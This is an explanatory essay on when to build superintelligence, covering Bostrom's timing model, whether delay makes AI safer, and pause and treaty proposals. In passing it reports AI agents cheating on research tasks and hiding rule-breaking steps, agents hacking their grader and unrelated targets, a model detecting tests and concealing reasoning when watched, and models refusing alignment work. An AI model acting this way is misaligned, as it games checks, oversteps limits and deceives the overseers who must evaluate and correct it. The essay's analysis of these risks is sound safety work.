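A single best launch date for the whole population hides large differences between people. In the main example, with a 50% risk and k = 0.1, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch almost immediately, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about thirteen years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and perhaps more to gain than comfortable people.

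Bostrom infers that a society that gives priority to the worse off should launch sooner. People in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, because their longer life expectancy outweighs their greater age. This answers an objection he considers, that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait.

Old people have fewer years left than young people but have already had more, so whether they count as worse off depends on how one weighs the two. Bostrom tests whether years already lived should count by imagining a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the younger one should have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far.

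A rival idea, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This would justify a much longer wait, because young people could lose a normal lifespan in a catastrophe and old people would gain little from living longer. Bostrom thinks the idea is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that they valued more life highly even in poor health.

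The argument from priority holds only if the worse off receive the benefits. Suppose that only one person in ten got the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years. The average after a successful launch would still be 176 years, so under the formula launching now would be better than never launching at any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would have taken that risk without any benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that the country or company that builds AGI might gain more than others, but sets the question aside. This is a serious omission, because the people with most reason to want an early launch are often the ones who wait longest for new medicine.

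### Results and assumptions

Bostrom's rule for when to launch follows mathematically from assuming that people face a constant risk of death, that the launch risk falls steadily, and that the aim is the longest possible average life. Anyone who disagrees with the result has to reject one of those assumptions or dispute the numbers.

The best launch date does not depend much on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 200 more years, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.5 to 11.4 years. If it gave them 60, the best wait would be about 20 years. The rate of safety progress, which the model takes as given, matters much more.

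The model also assumes that a launch ends either in long, healthy lives or in everyone's immediate death. A badly aligned AI, or a small group that controlled a well-aligned one, might instead keep people alive in misery, which would justify more caution than the model does. On the other hand, Bostrom mentions that some or all people might survive the launch of a misaligned superintelligence. In that case the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%.

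He adds that nobody has the control over the launch date that is assumed in the models, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He therefore says that the results alone do not support any particular policy.

### The objection that humanity's survival matters

Bostrom's paper dismayed the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, especially because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to make people think about future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means letting readers take away a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing which view to publish on first, and writes that the thought of policymakers using the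 paper gives him nightmares.

The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper in this way. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a "moral parliament". That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it also means that the paper's waiting times are not his overall recommendation, which by his own account would also depend on other moral views.

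Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this party should have very few votes. He argues that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble the whole future on a slim chance of immortality. If they had followed it, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under the now-or-never formula, a generation with 40 years left would indeed have gained, on average, by accepting a 97% chance of extinction for a 3% chance of 1,400 years. On a strict person-affecting view, the people who never existed as a result would have had no complaint.

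Bostrom answers that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for the living, and they often leave large debts to their successors. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy. He is right, and a modest concern for the future makes a noticeable difference. If people in the main example valued humanity's survival as much as their own 1,400 years, and the background risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, the best wait would rise from nine and a half years to about 17. They would then launch at a risk of 9% instead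 of 19%.

Even people who care only about those now alive may object that the model treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 19% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones makes the same assumption and notes that many people would reject it, which could make them more cautious. For example, parents usually hope that their children will outlive them. Most children do, but a failed launch would kill parents and children together.

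### Children and a world people understand

Kulveit also objected that a calculation of healthy years leaves out other things people want: happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and, for some, a world they understand. Häggström agrees, and suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand, though he offers no survey to support this.

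Bostrom had considered families in the paper. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but the grandchildren might accept an earlier one for her sake. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. That may be true of concern about how long relatives live, but it does not answer a parent who wants the family to continue, because a failed launch would end every family, while a delay would not. Bostrom told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

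Bostrom suggested that AI could help keep the world understandable by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He added that most people already don't understand how most technology works, and that even experts have no theory of quantum gravity. The comparison with today's technology is weak because experts do understand most of it, but AI's recent work on its own mathematical proofs gives some support to the idea that it could explain things better. For people who value understanding for its own sake, losing it would lower q1, the quality of life after the launch, and lengthen the wait.

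### Consent to the operation

Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. A surgeon who has calculated that an operation is worthwhile still has to ask the patient. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not demand unanimous agreement, because that would amount to a complete ban.

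Kulveit raised the same problem, and Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs is compatible with letting the patient decide, because an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful for people to know which way to push.

The reply is fair, but the surgery comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A heart patient risks only one life, whereas a launch would risk eight billion at once, and those people have different prospects and want it at different times. Launching today for a 90-year-old means launching today for a ten-year-old too. A worldwide vote would exclude many ten-year-olds, even though, on Bostrom's own figures, they are among the people with the most to gain from waiting.

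## Would more time make the transition safer?

Binder and Bostrom both assume a rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and their waiting times depend heavily on it. Nobody has measured the real rate, and people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous often disagree about delay because they guess different rates.

### Decades, or a year or two

Yudkowsky and Soares expect safety to take decades. They argue in their book that developers grow AI systems by training them and cannot choose the goals that result. They conclude that a superintelligence built with present methods would pursue its own aims and everyone would die. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine, in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, that six months was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first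 idea of AI and the systems of that year, and he thought safety, meaning only that the machine would not kill literally everyone, could easily take half as long. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

This is also why Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, deny that delay causes deaths. Sick people lose nothing by waiting for a superintelligence if it would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares think these people have better prospects with gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI built for medicine, and the preservation of brains until doctors can revive them. Brain preservation is a long shot, since nobody has revived a preserved brain. But their main argument is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic, which also favours waiting for decades if catastrophe is nearly certain today and the risk falls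 slowly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do behave badly in instructive ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

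Some invented figures show how far apart these positions are. If the risk is 50% and two more years of safety research would bring it down to 10%, the research would have to cut the risk by 55% a year. If the risk is 99% and thirty years of research would bring it down to 1%, the risk would fall by about 14% a year, and two extra years would leave it at 73%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is closer to Yudkowsky. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the research. Amodei writes in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the right choices can make the risk very small and that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier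 Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but their success is weak evidence about systems far more capable than the people guarding them.

The measures now under discussion would not add even Amodei's year. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company continued the practice.

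### What a month is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a model in which the speed of safety research is the main unknown. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving paying customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, and each better AI speeds up work on the next.

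The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet, and it has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a certain capability in use, and it builds up for as long as people use the model. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. In symbols, the hazard is

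[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research adds to S, which reduces both kinds of hazard for every later model. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan took most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, so H is 1.386. The group also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented that policy as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, and calculated that each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard to lower the risk that much.

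Pausing for a month reduces cumulative hazard by m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model people keep using during the pause. At the start, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Pausing for a month helps less the later it happens, because the model in use becomes more dangerous and new knowledge has less remaining hazard to reduce. From month 15.9 onwards, pausing adds more hazard than it removes. Only about two months of full-speed development would remain at that point, but roughly three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

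The result changes if the laboratory moves computing power from capability research to safety work during the pause. Safety research then gets eleven times as much computing power, but safety knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast because the model assumes diminishing returns. The table compares three ways of using the pause, with some figures calculated from Gan's formula.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Hazard saved by a month at the start | Month when pausing starts to hurt | Risk after a 12-month pause at the start |
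|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.057 | 14.8 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | 15.9 | 40% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 0.255 | 16.7 | 15% |

In this model, therefore, how people use a pause matters more than small differences in when they start it. But the table cannot show that a pause would work, because the 40% in the middle row is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan used that figure to set the productivity of safety research, and the other rows depend on it. The starting risk is also a judgment, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10%. With a starting risk of 10% and equally productive research, the first month of a pause would lower the risk only to about 9.2%. The turning point would still be month 15.9, because the benefits and drawbacks of waiting would shrink together.

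The turning point also depends on the laboratory keeping its newest model in use during the pause. If people could withdraw or confine the model, w would be smaller and a late pause would do more good. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that they could do this safely at present. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he sees a good chance that somebody would steal a very powerful AI, or the techniques for building it, while its makers held it back. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if laboratories go as fast as they can. If Christiano is right, laboratories do not yet have the security they would need to follow Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause.

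### Whether early lessons last

Gan's basic scenario assumes that lessons from weak models protect people equally well from strong ones. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that this would not have been true in 2023. Gan also tests a scenario in which half of all safety knowledge loses its value over the period. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 2.1, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. If the productivity of safety research also triples as the models improve, the best time is month 9.2. Starting the pause then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 if it begins immediately.

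Amodei could therefore be right that a pause in 2023 would have come too early, but in these examples pausing somewhat early does little harm, while pausing late can do much more.

A rival may also limit how long a pause can last. Gan allows about a year of delay, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks a competitor would need to catch up. Gan then asks whether a regulator could stay within that delay and also keep the hazard below 4.9% a month. To meet the hazard limit, safety knowledge would have to reduce the final model's state hazard to a fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be. This would take at least 17 of the 30 available months with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

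At 69%, one policy could make the transition safer. The laboratory would spend a year on safety research alone, then develop its AI at the original pace while still devoting all its spare computing power to safety. Gan puts the remaining risk of catastrophe at 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

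### The overhang argument

A pause may also make later progress more abrupt. During a pause in training stronger models, manufacturers can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better algorithms. Developers could use this stock of unused improvements, called an overhang, all at once when the pause ended. A sudden jump in capability would leave people less time to notice what a new system does wrong, correct it and try again.

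One participant in the online discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* expects progress to catch up only partly after a pause, so powerful AI would arrive later but the most dangerous stretch of development would be shorter. Suppose powerful AI is five years away, and developers pause for three years and then make those five years of progress in three. The AI arrives a year late, but people have three years to watch it develop instead of five. The pause is worthwhile only if they learn enough from existing models while it lasts. Another participant thinks a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that reduce the risk afterwards.

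In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory returns with four times the computing power, and this overhang helps by shortening the time it spends at each dangerous level. Under the same assumption, slowing capability research throughout, so that it takes 30 months instead of 18, raises the risk by about five points because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level.

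This holds only if the speed of each step forward doesn't affect how dangerous it is. People who worry about an overhang think hurried steps are more dangerous, since nobody has time to study one model before the next arrives. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if they are right.

A better reply is that developers need not use the overhang for capability research. After a year's pause, Gan's laboratory could follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety work or for customers, so the pause would cause no jump. But someone would have to hold every laboratory to that pace, and the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could bring very fast progress once the agreement ended. Christiano addresses the other part of the problem by proposing that laboratories pause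 work on algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready.

### Can AI speed up safety research?

Much of the hope for a short pause depends on AI doing the safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress after AGI, partly because AI would help with this research. There is now some direct evidence that AI can do it, at least where researchers can measure success.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each trial used about half an hour of training. The agents never saw the test questions,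 and a separate program rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents did not know existed and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures with human proposals, the agents did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

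The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The team excluded these runs, but its monitors may have missed others.

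Judging research is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores clearly differed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other leading models did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%.

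With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Agreement with researchers is also only a proxy for being right, since a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

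AI is improving much faster at another part of research, designing and interpreting experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on this skill, using eight problems typical of AI development. A researcher who matches the best expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as skilled. By that measure, the best models' skill doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

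Chen and colleagues' agents did well at safety research. AI does well on tasks with a score that it can raise by trying things. There is no such score for choosing which safety problem matters, or for deciding whether a system that behaves well has good aims. More of capability research can be measured, so automation may speed it up more than safety research unless people deliberately favour safety.

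Research that is hard to check could also mislead people about how safe they are. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways a plan to automate alignment could fail. An AI might sabotage the work. The work might find no solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI noticed, leading people to launch the next system in the false belief that it was safe. The paper concentrates on this last danger, which could arise without any sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of sabotage in tests of four leading models. Two of the models, both now superseded, often refused to help with the research.

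### Evidence that safety is behind

The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI capability is ahead of safety. In Amodei's account of the attack involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned agents could be capable enough to take over much of the internet.

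More time would do little to make the transition safer if companies ignore what they learn during it. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks this autumn after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

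Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more capable. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scores about the same as the old one on most alignment tests but is better at evading some checks on its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

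These cases are good evidence of a gap but reveal little about how quickly extra time would close it. They support Amodei's claim that researchers can learn a lot from current models, since nobody could have observed such behaviour in 2023. They also support Yudkowsky's doubts about present methods, because OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computers even though OpenAI had trained them to behave well.

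### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

Gan concludes that the most valuable evidence would show how much safety research reduces the hazard and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. Laboratories could start collecting evidence on the second point now by applying a fixed set of safety methods to each new generation of models and recording how much of the benefit remains. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models 4.7 times as large, which suggests that lessons from weak models can sometimes carry over. But those larger models were still well behind the best ones.

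Researchers could estimate the speed of safety research by holding a model fixed and recording how much a team reduces its dangerous behaviour each month, using tests the team has not seen. The model must also be unable to recognise the tests, or the results might measure only how well it behaves when watched. Astra already recognises tests about half the time.

Researchers could check AI's judgment against results instead of opinions by asking models and people to predict which safety proposals will work, then carrying the proposals out. They could also plant errors in finished research and count how many the reviewers find, which would show how likely false confidence is. For the overhang argument, it would help to know whether large jumps between models bring more unexpected behaviour than the same progress in small steps.

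Bad results from such tests would count heavily against the hope that one or two years are enough. Good results would support Amodei but would not fully answer Yudkowsky, because his argument is about the first system that people cannot correct, and every measurement would come from systems that people can still correct.

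## How could development be delayed or limited, and would rivals comply?

Gaining even a year for safety research requires holding back every developer that might otherwise reach superintelligence first. Proposals differ mainly in who would have the power to stop development. They range from the most centralised, in which a single machine would police the whole world, to the mildest, in which companies would wait a few weeks before using a new model to help build the next.

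### A machine to hold back other machines

The most centralised proposal comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people surpass apes. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good singularity.

The Nanny would watch the world through surveillance systems, online and in physical places, and control a huge number of robots. Its designers would program it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to stop any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly raising its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years,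 a number Goertzel chose for convenience. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that prevents the singularity permanently.

Goertzel argued that people cannot halt technology, that each advance lets smaller groups do more damage, and that human regulators are too slow to keep watch. He thought a very long ban on new technology would be undesirable anyway. He admitted that much of his personality rebelled against the idea of a Nanny, and compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary.

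Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. In response to a similar complaint, Goertzel said he thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigned itself into something vastly more intelligent, and a Nanny would not redesign itself in that way.

That removes one difficulty, but the Nanny would still have to judge correctly what most people would oppose, for two centuries, while holding so much power that nobody could overrule it. Goertzel wanted it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too. He also assumed that designers could write the goals in explicitly, but allowed that this might be harder with an AI whose workings they understood poorly, which is true of the systems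 developers train today.

### Limits that developers build in

Chalmers considered internal constraints, which each developer could place on what its own AIs can do or what they value. Developers could give an AI values friendly to humans, or start from emulations of human brains, whose faults are at least familiar. They could also make the first AIs strongly averse to creating successors, which would give people time to study one generation before allowing the next. Chalmers called this a cautious intelligence explosion.

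External constraints limit an AI's contact with people. Chalmers suggested running early systems inside a simulated world and observing their behavior before giving them any access to the real one. He thought the simulation could not be perfectly sealed, because an AI that people can observe can influence them. A partial seal might still work for the first systems above human level. It would work better if the AI knew little about human beings, so he advised developers to keep such information out. Developers have since trained their models on enormous amounts of human writing.

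Constraints like these end when the developer decides that the AI has earned more freedom. They also don't restrain competitors who leave them out, and Chalmers expected commercial and military competition to push developers to do so. A treaty would be meant to remove that pressure.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. They would offer other countries access to AI infrastructure and promises of security in return for joining, or use sanctions to press them to join. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part because partial restraint gains little time.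 They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere.

The treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of the calculations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Companies could keep running the AI they already had.

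To check compliance, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The number is so small because 16 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would reach the lower limit in roughly a week, though they would need about two years to reach the upper one.

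Better algorithms would weaken these limits, since developers could then train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. The treaty therefore bans some research as well, and inspectors would enforce that ban partly by interviewing researchers. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, because two people can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard, while a large data centre uses enough electricity to be detected.

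The treaty would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues believed that it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that no government had the will to sign it. They accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They think racing is worse on every count that matters, including the risk of authoritarian rule.

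### A slow climb to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, but the delay it describes is temporary. In its scenario, the world builds superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

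Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, is the fullest summary. Under the plan, both governments would order the few companies that make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would also trace existing chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of them. Owners would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country could audit the other's work. The equipment to do this without relying on trust would take a year or two to develop.

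From the early 2030s the two governments would raise their limits on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They would keep it in sealed data centres, much as Chalmers suggested for early systems, and other AIs and humans would monitor it. Billions of copies would then work on alignment. The pause would end when people were very sure this work had succeeded, around 2040 in the story. People would then give aligned AIs the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons, and the AIs would decide when it was safe to go further.

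The plan sets a target date because the agreement would become less reliable over time. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, then broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might achieve its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Technology would also keep advancing, and once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors could no longer find every machine capable of this.

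Critics have focused on the bargain itself. Under the plan, AI causes such rapid growth that each country must also limit its production of robots and computing power to a fourfold increase each year. A commentator in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many each country already had. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it describes at length how the governments would watch each other's computing but gives them no procedure for making joint decisions. They would therefore have no agreed way to settle a dispute over when to raise the ceiling.

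Even so, the target date gives Plan A an advantage over the draft treaty. A government is more likely to keep a fourteen-year promise that brings large and growing benefits than one that might last its citizens' lifetimes.

### Pacing and bans in one country

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. In the first, which a company can take alone, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, though some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian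 governments, as far as they will cooperate and outsiders can verify what they do.

The order matters because companies can't rely on each other's promises to slow down until somebody can check them. The November sequel turns the plan into an outline for American law. Amodei asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace development. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use through a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions.

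The speed limit targets what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which an AI builds its successor, and that successor builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so a law has to draw a line somewhere between that and full RSI. His answer is the 60-to-90-day wait, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Each much more capable model would start a new wait, so the rule would keep slowing development while it was in force, without stopping it.

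Lifland supports most of this but would act in a different order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate something like Plan A or the draft treaty. He would resume research only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing. He also estimates, using his group's model, that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

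Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Any such ban faces this difficulty, because forbidding only superintelligence takes effect too late, so lawmakers have to define which earlier steps to forbid. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which raises Amodei's question of where to draw the line. An American law would also bind only developers under US jurisdiction, and a later Congress could repeal it.

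### When stopping is in a country's own interest

Vinge thought no ban could hold, because whoever broke it would gain too much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to identify when that is true. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer damage C, which can be many times larger than the payoff for winning safely.

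A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing this catastrophe, and a pausing state has none. Racing, however, improves a state's chance of winning. Its expected payoff is

P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where P is its chance of winning, s is its own level of safety and r is its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

In this example, two states are equally capable, W = 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. The table gives one state's payoff, calculated from the formula, for three values of C.

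| This state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although they would have gotten 0.50 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge described. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty.

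When C is 3, a state does best by copying its rival, so mutual pausing and a mutual race are both stable. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. When C is 2, that threshold rises to 79%. The game has this form for every C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Within that range, inspections could determine whether the states pause or race, because they give each state a reason to believe the other will pause.

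Mutual pausing is easier to sustain when victory is less decisive. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, mutual pausing becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the winner.

Suppose one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should pause if C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The state behind would join a pause only if C were above about 3.6, because a pause that preserves the gap leaves it with a 12% chance of winning. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

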